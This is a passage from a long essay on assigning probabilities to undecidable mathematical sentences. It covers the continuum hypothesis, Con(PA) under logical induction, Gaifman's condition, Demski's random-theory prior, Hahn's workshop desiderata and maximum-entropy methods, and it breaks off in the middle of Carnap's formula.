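Set theorists disagree about whether some independent sentences have a truth value. The best-known example is the *continuum hypothesis* (CH), which states that every infinite set of real numbers can be matched one-to-one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers, so no infinite size lies in between. David Hilbert listed it first among his open problems in 1900. Gödel later showed that ZFC can't refute CH, and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC can't prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent. A counterexample to CH would be an infinite set of real numbers, which no program could check, so the argument about Π1 sentences does not apply.

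In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse*, Hamkins (2011) argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe of sets, and that CH holds in some of these universes and fails in others. He relies on *forcing*, Cohen's method for extending a universe by adding new sets to it. Every universe has one extension in which CH is true and another in which it is false, so Hamkins compares CH to a light switch. Forcing does not change the whole numbers, so every sentence of arithmetic keeps its truth value. Adding CH or its denial to ZFC therefore yields no new theorems about whole numbers or computer programs.

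Hamkins is a realist about all of the universes and doesn't conclude that CH is meaningless. He regards the question as settled, and the answer as what set theorists know about where CH holds and where it fails. He also argues that nobody will settle it the way set theorists once hoped, by deriving CH or its denial from an obviously true principle. Set theorists have worked in both kinds of universe, so a principle that ruled one kind out would no longer look obvious to them.

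His main example is Chris Freiling's argument against CH. Suppose that every real number x is assigned a countable set f(x) of real numbers, meaning a set whose members can be listed one after another. We throw two darts at the number line. A countable set is negligible compared with the whole line, so the second dart should miss the set assigned to the number the first dart hit, and by symmetry the first dart should miss the set assigned to the second number. Freiling proposed as an axiom that, for every such f, some two numbers lie outside each other's sets, and he proved that this axiom is equivalent to the negation of CH. Many mathematicians were unmoved, because they knew that some sets are too irregular for there to be any meaningful chance of hitting them, and that CH itself implies that some sets look tiny from one direction and enormous from another.

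The case for a single answer often starts from *second-order* logic, which can make statements about all the subsets of a collection as well as about its members. A commenter under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a post about the universal prior, holds that the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value in the standard interpretation of second-order ZFC, although no proof system proposed so far can establish it. The commenter would build this into a prior, so that describing a bit as "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1" should add to the probability of whichever bit is correct, even though nobody knows which that is.

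Hamkins reports a related argument by the philosopher and set theorist Donald Martin. Sets come in levels, and each level contains all the subsets of the level below. If two people's concepts of set agree up to some level, and both really do include all the subsets, then they agree at the next level too. The two concepts therefore never diverge, and CH has the same answer in both. Hamkins replies that the comparison assumes a shared background in which "all the subsets" already has a definite meaning, and whether there is such a background is what the two sides disagree about. I find no way in these arguments to force either side to give in. -

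If CH has a truth value, a logical inductor over ZFC cannot learn it, because the deductive process supplies only proofs. Mathematicians who look for the answer use other kinds of reasons, and these can change. Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, notes that W. Hugh Woodin, a leading set theorist, first argued against CH and later for it. Hamkins also imagines a history in which Newton and Leibniz clearly described infinitely small quantities as members of a second, larger number system. CH guarantees that, among systems with as many members as there are real numbers, only one fits the modern version of that description. Hamkins argues that mathematicians would then have come to see CH as an axiom that calculus needs. If he is right, a prior that copied mathematicians' attitudes would give CH a high or low probability depending on the order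 in which they made their discoveries.

If CH has no single truth value, it is unclear what its price is a probability of. *Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023) discusses a definition of truth that Woodin described for universes connected by forcing. A sentence is true if it holds in all of them and false if it fails in all of them, so CH is neither. If shares paid out only on truth in this sense, a share in CH and a share in its denial would both be worthless, yet coherence requires their prices to add up to 1 dollar. A pluralist therefore can't read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance that CH is true. The price might instead express how likely it is that someone who talks about sets has a universe with CH in mind. Many different prices could be reasonable for that purpose, so the permissive view is strongest here.

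Hamkins would extend pluralism to the whole numbers. The usual proof that there is only one structure of whole numbers refers to all sets of numbers, and different arithmetic statements can be true in different models of ZFC. He expects that mathematicians will eventually find an equivalent of forcing for arithmetic, which would shake their confidence that the numbers are unique. Con(PA) might then be true on one concept of number and false on another.

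Even so, the argument about Π1 sentences would hold within each universe. In a universe where Con(PA) is false, some object counts as a finite proof of a contradiction from PA. PA therefore refutes every sentence there, including Con(PA), so Con(PA) is not independent in that universe. Anyone who doubts that "finite" has a definite meaning must also doubt that "PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA)" does. The same doubt applies to the logical induction criterion, which refers to days, running times and unlimited gains.

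### What an error about Con(PA) costs

A permissivist can concede that Alice is wrong about Con(PA) and reply that every logical inductor is wrong about it to some degree. Non-dogmatism keeps the limit below 1 for every independent sentence, true or not. Garrabrant and colleagues add that no computable method can have a coherent limit and also become certain of every universal statement whose instances all hold. Failing a standard that no such reasoner can meet is a poor reason to reject one of them, although Bob is still closer to the truth than Alice.

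Someone who is sure of Con(PA) can also add it to the base theory, and its price will then go to 1 dollar. On this reply, trust in PA belongs in the axioms, not the prior. But the enlarged theory has its own consistency statement, which is also Π1 and independent of that theory. The reasons for trusting PA support that statement too, and the one after it. However many of these statements we add, the price of the next one still depends on the prior.

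The same commenter on CH gives a reason to doubt the deflationary reply that the error is harmless. The P = NP problem is, in effect, whether a fast program exists for a large family of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. Perhaps no proposed formal system can settle it, but people still have to decide whether to look for such a program. If one exists, they could find it and profit from it without ever proving that it always works.

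A deflationist can answer that any actual search has a deadline, so what matters is whether it will find, within ten years say, a program that handles puzzles of a certain size. PA can settle that question by a finite calculation, so the question is not independent of PA. This answer works for a search with a fixed deadline, but independent sentences also help people predict theorems. Adding Con(PA) to PA vastly shortens the proofs of some of PA's theorems, so a reasoner who trusts Con(PA) can foresee those theorems long before they are proved in PA alone. A logical inductor eventually learns any efficiently generated pattern of theorems, whatever probability it gives Con(PA), but the logical induction criterion puts no limit on how long that takes.

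The error can also cost money directly. Suppose Alice prices the denial of Con(PA) at 99 cents and will pay that much for a promise of 1 dollar on the day someone finds a contradiction in PA. If Carol sells her one promise a day, Carol never has to pay, and Alice loses 99 cents a day forever. This is not exploitation under the logical induction criterion, because there is always some open world where Con(PA) is false, and in that world Carol owes Alice a dollar for every promise. Bob would lose only 1 cent a day on the same terms.

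The permissive side can object to how Alice values the promise. Suppose that her probabilities are the limit of a logical inductor and that the search for a contradiction checks finitely many proofs each year. For each year, PA proves that the search will find nothing, so Alice assigns probability zero to a payment that year. If the value of a dollar to her depends on the year it arrives, and she adds up the promise's value year by year, every term is zero and she should pay nothing. The same is true of Bob. The difference between 1% and 99% then doesn't affect what either of them will pay, but Alice is still certain for each year that the search will find no contradiction that year, while being 99% sure that a contradiction exists.

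## The view that instances should make a universal statement certain

Alice is certain, for each year, that the search will find no contradiction in PA, but she is also 99% sure that PA contains one. An old view in logic rules out this combination. If "for every n, φ(n)" means only that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on all hold, then someone who is certain of every instance should also be certain of the universal statement.

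An assignment of probabilities P meets *Gaifman's condition* if, for every property φ that the language can express,

P(for every n, φ(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)).

The laws of probability already imply half of this equality. Each conjunction on the right implies the shorter ones before it, so the probabilities cannot rise as n grows. The universal statement implies all the conjunctions, so the limit of their probabilities is at least as high as its own probability. Gaifman's condition adds that the limit is no higher.

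Equivalently, the probability that some number has a property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it. Alice violates this condition because she gives 99% probability to the existence of a contradiction, but 0% to the existence of one with at most a million symbols, or at most any other number of symbols.

### Which numbers "every" covers

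Gaifman introduced the condition in *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), which is also the source of the coherence test for logical inductors. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named the condition after him two years later. Gaifman and Snir made it part of their definition of a probability in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982).

Gaifman and Snir use a language that combines arithmetic with empirical predicates, such as "the nth toss lands heads". They were not trying to describe uncertainty about mathematics. Their possible worlds differ in how the tosses land, but all have the ordinary numbers and the same pure mathematics. A sentence of pure arithmetic therefore has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Con(PA) gets probability 1 by definition, and only sentences about the tosses can have probabilities in between.

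*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026) proves that Gaifman's condition holds in a setting like this without being assumed separately. The set of worlds in which the first n tosses all land heads shrinks as n grows. Any world with a tail has its first tail at some ordinary number, and it drops out of the set when n reaches that number. So the set shrinks to exactly the worlds in which every toss lands heads, and its probability shrinks to the probability of that universal statement.

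Mercier and colleagues also explain why someone might want to fix the numbers in advance. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty should remain after every observation in an endless sequence has been made. Someone more practical may accept that the world contains things outside the sequence but want a logic of induction only for the things we will come across.

The limit of a logical inductor over PA also gives weight to completions that have only nonstandard models. As n grows, the set of completions in which the first n instances hold shrinks to those in which the instance for every ordinary number holds. In some of these, the universal statement still fails because it has a counterexample larger than every ordinary number. The total probability of these completions equals the gap between the two sides of Gaifman's condition.

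Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, give a simple example of the gap. They take the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, add a separate line of numbers that is endless in both directions, and define a property B that holds for every number except one on the added line. Someone certain that this is the right structure gives B(0), B(1), B(2) and every other nameable instance probability 1, but gives "every number has B" probability 0.

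### Learning that all ravens are black

Hutter and colleagues want the condition because it helps with learning. They ask what probability a sentence should have, given the probabilities of some others, and one of their requirements is that evidence should be able to confirm universal hypotheses. Their test case is an old puzzle in the philosophy of science about how confident an observer should be that all ravens are black after seeing a great many ravens, all of them black.

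Let "all" stand for the statement that every raven is black and "first n" for the statement that the first n are. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(all | first n) = P(all and first n) / P(first n) = P(all) / P(first n).

The second step holds because "all" implies "first n". As n grows, P(first n) falls towards a limit L, so the observer's confidence rises towards P(all) / L. This is 1 exactly when P(all) is positive and L equals P(all). Gaifman's condition requires the second of these.

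Suppose that P(all) is 0.6 and the probabilities of the conjunctions level off at 0.8. The observer starts out 60% confident that all ravens are black. By the time P(first n) has fallen to 0.9, confidence has risen to 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%. But it never gets past

0.6 / 0.8 = 75%,

however many black ravens turn up.

Dividing up the observer's initial probability shows why it stalls. The observer assigns 0.6 to every raven being black, 0.2 to there being a non-black raven at some ordinary number, and 0.2 to there being non-black ravens only at nonstandard numbers. Observation gradually eliminates the second possibility, but the ratio between the first and third stays at three to one.

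An observer whose prior meets Gaifman's condition can also learn nothing from instances, if P(all) is zero. Suppose the observer treats the colours of ravens like tosses of a fair coin. Then P(first n) is 2^(-n), which tends to 0 as n grows, and P(all) is 0. After a million black ravens, this observer still gives the next one a 50% chance of being black and is certain that a non-black raven exists.

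Gaifman and Snir prove that, under their definition, the probabilities of sentences without "every" or "some" determine the probabilities of all other sentences. If we set those probabilities by a simple rule such as coin tossing, we therefore ensure, perhaps without noticing, that no evidence will ever support a universal hypothesis. Hutter and colleagues conclude that we should consider universal statements when we construct a prior, even if we only want to predict the colour of the next raven.

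### A prior that meets the condition

Learning thus requires both Gaifman's condition and some form of non-dogmatism, but the form that logical inductors satisfy is too strong to combine with Gaifman's condition. PA proves, for each n, that no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols, so every conjunction of these statements has probability 1. Gaifman's condition then requires Con(PA) to have probability 1 and its denial to have probability 0. But PA doesn't refute the denial, so a reasoner that is non-dogmatic in this sense has to give it a positive probability.

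Hutter and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held in the nineteenth century that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. They require a positive probability only for sentences that have a *separating* model. In a separating model, any two properties the language can express that differ at all differ on something the language can name. The names for numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so a universal statement about numbers that fails in such a model fails for an ordinary number. Con(PA) holds in every separating model of PA.

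The construction of the prior is short:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model.
2. For the sentence in place i on the list, pick one separating model in which it is true.
3. Give that model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1.
4. Let the probability of any sentence be the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

If "all ravens are black" is third on the list, for example, its probability is at least 1/12. Every sentence with a separating model likewise gets positive probability. The prior also meets Gaifman's condition, because it puts no weight on models with hidden counterexamples. Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model exactly when it has both properties.

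They leave open the order of the list and the choice of models. If we moved "all ravens are black" to the hundredth place, the construction would guarantee it a probability of only about one in ten thousand. But as long as every raven is black, an observer with either prior still becomes certain of it in the end, although the theorem gives no rate. Gaifman and Snir show more generally that, under fairly broad conditions, two people who give probability zero to the same sentences will almost surely approach agreement as evidence comes in. Subjectivists appeal to this convergence, and they are justified in doing so in the case of ravens.

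Mercier and colleagues prove that only one coherent assignment of probabilities over PA meets Gaifman's condition, and it gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. For pure arithmetic, then, anyone who accepts the condition has a complete answer to which limit is right. But a reasoner couldn't use that answer, because no program can carry out the construction of Hutter and colleagues, and Garrabrant and colleagues report that no program can even approach the resulting probabilities in the limit.

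The condition also depends on what the language can name. Suppose we add an operator that turns a description into a name, so that "the number that does not have B" counts as a name. In the structure with two lines of numbers, the one exception to B now has a name, and from there we can name every other number on the second line. The model becomes separating, and the instances are no longer only the ordinary numbers. Seeing B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on would no longer make "every number has B" certain, even in the limit.

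Hutter and colleagues leave this operator out of their logic and say they know no other way to avoid the problem. We can rewrite sentences without the operator, so the logic loses little by omitting it. Still, the condition picks out the ordinary numbers only because the language has names for those numbers and no others. It doesn't give an independent explanation of "ordinary number" to a critic who doubts that the term has a definite meaning.

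### Certain of every instance, unsure of Con(PA)

Garrabrant and colleagues include a version of the condition, called *Gaifman inductivity*, among their seventeen desirable properties. It requires that a reasoner's probability for a true Π1 sentence approach 1 as the reasoner sees more instances of the sentence. Logical inductors do not have this property, and Con(PA) is a counterexample.

Let φ(n) be "no proof of a contradiction from PA has n or fewer symbols", so that Con(PA) is "for every n, φ(n)". PA proves each φ(n), so the price of every conjunction of them converges to 1 dollar. The limit for Con(PA) is below 1, as it is for every independent sentence, and for some logical inductor it is 0.7. For that inductor, the two sides of Gaifman's condition are

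P∞(Con(PA)) = 0.7 and the limit of P∞(φ(0) and ... and φ(n)) = 1.

The remaining 0.3 is on completions whose models contain a nonstandard-length "proof" of a contradiction. The inductor can therefore assign 30% probability to there being a proof of a contradiction, while assigning zero probability to there being one of any particular standard length.

Conditioning on the first n instances leaves the probability of Con(PA) at 0.7 / 1 = 0.7, because P∞ already assigns probability 1 to every φ(n). The observer of ravens, by contrast, went from 60% to 75%. All logical inductors over PA fail the condition in this way and differ only in how far their probability for Con(PA) falls below 1.

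The deductive process could not have corrected this, because no theorem of PA counts against the completions that share the 0.3. To infer Con(PA) from its instances, the inductor would have to draw a conclusion from infinitely many theorems at once, but a proof in PA has only finitely many steps.

Whether this is a defect depends on what a share in Con(PA) is a bet on. A defender of logical induction can say that "for every n" covers whatever the axioms of PA allow it to cover. The axioms allow nonstandard numbers, so a reasoner who has only the axioms should leave the question open. Supporters of Gaifman's condition can reply that people who ask whether PA is consistent want to know about proofs that someone could write down, which all have finite lengths. I think the supporters are right about that question, and 0.7 is too low. But they rely on an understanding of "finite" that the axioms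 of PA don't supply.

### Trust up to any computable bound

A logical inductor does come to trust PA in the weaker sense already mentioned. For any computable function f, its price on day n for "PA yields no contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 dollar. For example, f(n) can be a tower of n tens, so f(1) is 10, f(2) is 10^10 and f(3) is 10^(10^10).

This result follows from a more general theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call *provability induction*. If an efficient program writes out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1 dollar, however long the proofs are. The sentences about f(n) form such a list. Each is a theorem, even though no physical computer could check all the strings of that length, and each is quick to write because it can mention the program for f instead of spelling out f(n).

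Suppose the theorem failed, and the price of the nth sentence on day n kept falling below 90 cents. A trader could buy one share on such a day, hold it until the deductive process had ruled out every world in which the sentence is false, and then repeat the process with a later sentence. Each share would end up worth a dollar, so the trader would gain at least 10 cents a round and never have more than a dollar at stake. The waits might be very long, but the number of rounds is unlimited, so the trader would exploit the market.

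Once n is large enough, the inductor is nearly certain on day n that any proof of a contradiction in PA would be far too long for anyone to write down. This largely addresses the worry about actually running into a contradiction.

The stalled observer of ravens is in a similar position. The probability that all the ordinary ravens are black starts at 0.8. Given that the first n are black, it is 0.8 / P(first n are black), which tends to 1 as n grows. So an observer who is stuck at 75% on the universal statement still becomes practically certain that no non-black raven will ever turn up.

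The limit of a logical inductor makes such predictions too. Suppose the base theory has no axioms about a new predicate B. A program can list B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, so non-dogmatism for infinite lists keeps the probabilities of their conjunctions above a fixed positive number. The probability of B(n + 1) given all the earlier instances therefore tends to 1, though the inductor can remain uncertain about "for every n, B(n)".

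The remaining failure still does some harm. The inductor's trust in PA develops separately for each function f, and the day it arrives depends on f. On any given day, the published algorithm gives a price above zero to only finitely many sentences, so its price for "PA yields no contradiction in m or fewer symbols" is 0 for all but finitely many numbers m. The inductor's trust extends to greater lengths over time, but it never covers every length on any one day.

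The doubt about Con(PA) also extends to other sentences, such as Gödel's original unprovable sentence. PA proves that the two are equivalent, so their probabilities have the same limit, 0.7 in the example. A mathematician who trusts PA would accept Gödel's sentence as true, but this inductor's probability that it is false converges to 30%, even though the probability of each of the sentence's instances converges to 1.

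With Π2 sentences, the inductor can be wrong about single instances. One example is the twin prime conjecture, whose nth instance is "there is a pair of twin primes above n". If the conjecture is true, PA proves each instance by exhibiting a pair, and provability induction applies as before. If instead there is a last pair, but PA cannot prove that it is the last, then "there is another pair above this one" is false but PA never refutes it, so a logical inductor gives it a positive probability in the limit. Gaifman's condition would require a probability of 0, because PA can rule out another pair between the last pair and any particular number.

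All logical inductors come to trust PA's consistency up to computable bounds, so this trust doesn't help to choose between them either. An inductor whose probability for Con(PA) converges to 0.01 becomes nearly certain, in time, that PA has no contradiction shorter than a tower of n tens, as does one whose probability converges to 0.99.

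## The view that the prior should be written down and justified

For pure arithmetic, only one distribution satisfies Gaifman's condition, and no program can compute or even approach it. Some researchers have instead looked for a distribution that a program can at least approach, and for reasons to choose it over the alternatives.

Hahn wrote up one such attempt in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, after a MIRI workshop in December 2013, almost three years before *Logical Induction*. The note describes a mathematician with a finite memory, who assigns probabilities only to the sentences in some finite set S. The probabilities must be coherent as far as S allows. Two equivalent sentences must have the same probability if S contains every line of a proof that they are equivalent; otherwise, their probabilities may differ. When the mathematician accepts a new axiom, Bayes'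 theorem gives the new probabilities.

Many priors meet these requirements, so the workshop looked for further properties that a good one should have. Hahn lists four:

1. A program can compute the prior from S and can quickly approximate the effect of a new axiom. Without this, nobody could use the prior.
2. As S grows to include every sentence, the probabilities approach a coherent limit, and the order in which we add the sentences makes no difference to it. Otherwise the probability of Con(PA) could depend on what the mathematician happened to think about first.
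3. A sentence with ℓ symbols has a probability of at least 2^(-ℓ), unless coherence forces it to be 0. This keeps every hypothesis in play, for the same reason as Cromwell's rule.
4. If the mathematician learns that 90% of the sentences φ(0), φ(1), ..., φ(N) are true, each of them should have a probability of about 90%, unless coherence demands something else. The mathematician can then apply a general statistic to a single case.

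The third property resembles the Occam bounds on logical inductors, but without the constant C, which varies between inductors. Every prior with this property gives a sentence of 20 symbols a probability of at least about one in a million, so the property, like the Occam bounds, still allows almost any probability for the sentence. The fourth property took up most of the discussion, and Hahn calls it subtle and difficult to formalize.

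### Building a theory at random

The proposal that Hahn considers closest to satisfactory is an earlier one. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, starts from a defect in the universal prior. If we let the nth bit stand for the nth sentence, as in cousin_it's proposal, the prior takes no account of what the bits mean. After learning that a sentence is true, it can still give some probability to the sentence's negation. Demski therefore builds consistency into the prior itself:

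1. Draw a sentence at random, with simpler sentences likelier than complicated ones.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and discard it otherwise.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that this process ever keeps it. Demski suggests drawing the random sentences from a simple grammar that picks each piece of a sentence with some fixed probability. Longer sentences take more picks, so they come up less often.

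The resulting probabilities obey the laws of probability. Every sentence has a positive chance on each draw, so a sentence that never conflicts with the sentences we keep must eventually be drawn. A provable sentence never conflicts with anything consistent, so its probability is 1. If we have kept A, and A implies B, then we discard anything that contradicts B, because it also contradicts A, so B eventually joins the theory. For every sentence, the theory ends up containing either that sentence or its negation, so the process draws a completion at random. To get a prior for arithmetic, we can start with the axioms of PA already in the theory and discard whatever contradicts them.

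Mercier and colleagues describe a version without the randomness, which goes through all the sentences in a fixed order and adds each one unless the theory so far refutes it. This produces a single completion, so every sentence has a probability of 0 or 1 that no later evidence can change. They get a more useful prior by averaging several completions built from different starting points.

No program can carry out Demski's process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the old ones. Demski shows how to approximate the probability of a sentence A by sampling. We build a theory by drawing sentences at random, search for contradictions for a limited time after each draw, and remove the last sentence if we find one. We stop when the theory contains A or its negation, record which, and start again with a longer time limit. As the limit rises, undetected contradictions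 become rarer and the share of theories containing A approaches A's probability.

The prior is thus limit-computable, and Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent prior over the sentences of arithmetic is computable. They don't find limit-computability much of a consolation, since at no stage can we say even whether the current estimate is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but they usually know how fast their errors shrink. If S is finite, a program can compute the probabilities exactly, though Hahn doubts that it could do so quickly. (What happens to the probabilities as theorems keep arriving is a separate difficulty.)

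### A language with two atomic sentences

Suppose that a small language has the atomic sentences A and B, and that we draw from only five sentences. A, "not A", B and "not B" have a weight of 2/9 each, and the longer sentence "A and B" has a weight of 1/9. The chance that A ends up in the theory depends on the first draw:

| First sentence | Chance of drawing it | Chance that A ends up in the theory |
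|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 1 |
| "A and B" | 1/9 | 1 |
| B | 2/9 | 3/5 |
| "not B" | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| "not A" | 2/9 | 0 |

If B comes first, we next wait for a sentence that decides A. Both A and "A and B" decide it in favour, with a total weight of 3/9, and "not A" decides it against, with a weight of 2/9. If "not B" comes first, "A and B" is now contradictory, which leaves A and "not A" with equal weights. The probability of A is therefore

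2/9 + 1/9 + (2/9 × 3/5) + (2/9 × 1/2) = 26/45,

or about 58%.

Nothing in logic favours A over its negation here. Giving all five sentences the same weight raises the probability of A to 19/30, or 63%. The choice of vocabulary also affects the probability. Suppose some people's atomic sentences are C, which means "not A", and D, which means "not B", and they draw from C, "not C", D, "not D" and "C and D" with the original weights. They give C a probability of 58%, and so A a probability of 42%. They agree with us about what follows from what, and have no evidence that we lack. They differ from us only in having a shorter sentence for "neither A nor B".

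In the full language we can draw all these sentences, but the short ones still have more weight. Some of the differences in weight have nothing to do with simplicity in the ordinary sense. Demski's predicates are numbered, and in the example grammar we write a number one digit at a time, with probability 1/11 for each digit and 1/11 for stopping. Predicate 7 has probability 1/121 and predicate 42 has probability 1/1,331. If 7 means "is prime" and 42 means "is a square", swapping the two labels makes a given short sentence about squares eleven times as likely to come up on a given draw.

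These choices can almost entirely determine the probability of an independent sentence. For example, we can add a symbol q to the language of PA, with an axiom that q is true exactly when PA is inconsistent, and choose a grammar that produces q on 99% of draws. If q comes up first, we keep it because PA doesn't refute it, so Con(PA) ends with a probability of at most 1%. If the symbol stands for Con(PA) instead, the probability is at least 99%. Demski's construction can therefore give Alice's probability or Bob's. Nobody would defend either grammar, but to reject them we need a view about which notation is natural for arithmetic, and the rest of the construction doesn't supply one.

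Demski's main argument for the prior is its breadth. The universal prior dominates every computable distribution over strings of bits, so it needs at most a fixed amount of extra evidence to reach any conclusion that such a distribution reaches. Demski encodes strings of bits in first-order logic and compares the resulting prior with a variant of the universal prior, built from programs that can print the bits in any order but are excluded if they contradict themselves. Demski conjectures that each of these two priors needs at most a constant multiple of the evidence the other needs, and outlines an argument but not a full proof.

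If the conjecture is right, someone who uses Demski's prior to predict a sequence will learn any regularity it has after enough observations, whichever reasonable notation they use. The choice of a universal machine in Solomonoff's theory of prediction can be defended in the same way. This defence fails for Con(PA), as the subjectivists' appeal to convergence does, because the effect of the notation never disappears.

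### Applying a 90% rule to a single case

Hahn reports that Demski's prior has the second and third properties on the workshop's list. It seems to lack the fourth, as Paul Christiano first noticed.

Let φ be a new predicate that appears in no axioms, and suppose that φ(n) and its negation always have the same weight. Each φ(n) then has a probability of 50%. Now suppose we learn that exactly 90% of the sentences from φ(1) to φ(10^100) are true, and run the process with this as an axiom. At first we accept φ(n) or its negation with equal chances. After about 2 × 10^99 of these choices, a tenth of all the sentences are false, which is all the axiom allows, so the rest must be true.

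If the sentences came up in a random order, each would have a one-in-five chance of being among those decided by a toss, and its probability would be

(1/5 × 1/2) + (4/5 × 1) = 9/10.

But sentences about numbers with short names come up first. The sentence φ(7) is almost certain to be decided by a toss, so its probability is about 50%. This makes 7 five times as likely to be an exception as the rule suggests. Hahn also considers the last 100 digits of the integer part of 7^(7^(7^7)) × π. They form a number that looks like any other in the range, but it has a short description, so the sentence about it also gets a probability of about 50%.

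Using the rule as an axiom can give different probabilities from conditioning on it. Suppose exactly nine of ten sentences are true. If we treat this as an axiom and decide the sentences in order by fair coin tosses, the first is false half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. If we toss for all ten and then condition on exactly nine being true, the ten possible patterns are equally likely, so each sentence has the correct 90% probability of being true.

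In Demski's prior, a random theory may make the rule true because we drew the rule early or because the tosses happened to come out that way. The chance of this coincidence is about 1% with ten sentences. With 10^100 sentences, it is so small that in almost all the theories left after conditioning, we drew the rule early or drew something that implies it. Christiano's argument therefore still applies to the theories that contain the rule and nothing more specific. Other theories contain a pattern such as "φ(n) is false exactly when n is a multiple of 10", which implies the rule and makes φ(7) true. The probability of φ(7) depends on how much weight such patterns have, and it need not be 90%.

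Hahn describes three ideas for a repair, none of them finished:

- Christiano suggested defining the prior as the coherent one that maximizes something like entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread.
- We could learn a different fact, namely that a φ(n) drawn at random *with the grammar's own weights* is true 90% of the time. Simple cases would then count for more in the statistic too. The language has no way to refer to those weights, so we would have to add one. Hahn thought this the most promising repair.
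- We could use compression. A long list of sentences of which 90% are true carries less information than a list of fair tosses, so some shorter list of other sentences determines it. Drawing groups of sentences together might exploit this.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors with tests of this kind in mind. Their seventeen desirable properties include learning statistical patterns, and the price of "the nth of these distant digits of π is a 7" does approach 10 cents. But the deductive process eventually settles each of those claims, so traders can profit from prices that ignore the frequency. Hahn's φ appears in no axiom except the 90% rule, so no proof ever settles φ(7). By the density theorem, some logical inductor that accepts the rule as an axiom has a limiting probability of 50% for φ(7), and another has 5%. Logical inductors have the fourth property for sequences of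 provable or refutable sentences, but they needn't have it for the independent sentences in Hahn's example.

### Spreading probability as evenly as possible

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that we should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the evidence. If the possible cases are ω1, ω2 and so on, the entropy of P is

H(P) = -(P(ω1) log P(ω1) + P(ω2) log P(ω2) + ...).

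Entropy is largest when all the cases are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, a 50–50 split between two cases has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, gives the example of an experiment with four possible outcomes, where we know only that the first happens 10% of the time. We should give the first outcome a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.3, because any other split of the remaining 0.9 would favour an outcome for no reason.

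This principle handles the 90% rule correctly. The evidence leaves only the patterns in which exactly 90% of the sentences are true. The distribution with the most entropy gives all of these patterns the same probability, so each sentence gets 90%, whether or not its number has a short name. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* bases a method on counting possible worlds in this way and notes that equal probability for all worlds is the simplest case of maximum entropy.

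Williamson also offers a justification that doesn't rely on intuitions about fairness. Suppose we don't know which decisions our beliefs will guide, and want a general measure of how much we could lose by holding them. Williamson assumes that we lose nothing if we were certain of what turns out to be true, that we lose more the less probable we thought it, that the loss depends on no other probabilities, and that losses on independent questions add up. These assumptions make the loss proportional to -log P(ω), where ω is the case that turns out to be true. Someone who gives two cases 50% each then loses 1 bit whatever happens, while someone who gives them 90% and 10% risks losing 3.3 bits. In general, if the evidence comes down to finitely many constraints on sentences without "every" or "some", the distribution with the most entropy has the smallest worst-case expected loss.

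So "justified" here means cautious. This standard is clearer than simplicity, but it assumes that we have already divided the possibilities into cases, and for independent sentences we can do this in many ways. If the cases are Con(PA) and its denial, an even spread gives Con(PA) a probability of 50%. If we also consider the consistency of ZFC, which implies Con(PA), there are three cases, and PA is consistent in two of them, so the probability is 2/3. With ten consistency statements, each implied by the next and with Con(PA) the weakest, Con(PA) is true in ten of eleven cases, so its probability is 91%. If we instead list Con(PA) and nine successively weaker consequences of it that PA still can't prove, Con(PA) is true in only one of eleven cases, so its probability is 9%.

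Williamson answers the general form of this objection by saying that the cases should be the basic possibilities our language can express. He reasons that languages develop because they help people describe the world efficiently, so a language itself carries evidence. This is reasonable for words for colours or diseases, but it is harder to believe that the list of consistency statements logicians have found interesting is evidence of how likely PA is to be consistent.

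The dependence on language has limits. Williamson cites a proof that adding new predicates changes no conclusions, provided the evidence again reduces to constraints on sentences without "every" or "some". New words make no difference if no premise connects them with the old ones. In the example of the consistency statements, the new sentences are logically connected with Con(PA), so they change its probability.

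### Universal statements get probability zero

Williamson extends the principle to languages with infinitely many names t1, t2, t3, …, even though they have no finite list of cases. Without evidence, the extended principle makes every atomic sentence an independent fair coin toss. This is the prior of the observer who treated the colours of ravens as coin tosses, and it gives "every raven is black" a probability of 0. Williamson reports more generally that, without evidence, every sentence that names no particular individual gets a probability of either 0 or 1. This violates the third property on the workshop's list.

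Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson show in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic* that the approach agrees with conditioning this uniform prior on the evidence, provided the evidence has positive prior probability. Observing a million black ravens therefore leaves the probability that the next raven is black at 50%.

Williamson accepts this and puts the learning somewhere else. If statistical methods tell us, on the basis of a sample, that between 70% and 80% of ravens are black, we should add as a premise that the next raven is black with a probability in that range. The principle then selects 70%, the value nearest to an even split. Williamson contrasts this with the work of Rudolf Carnap, who built learning into the prior. After k observations of which m were positive, Carnap's probability for the next one is

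(m + λ/2) / (k + λ),

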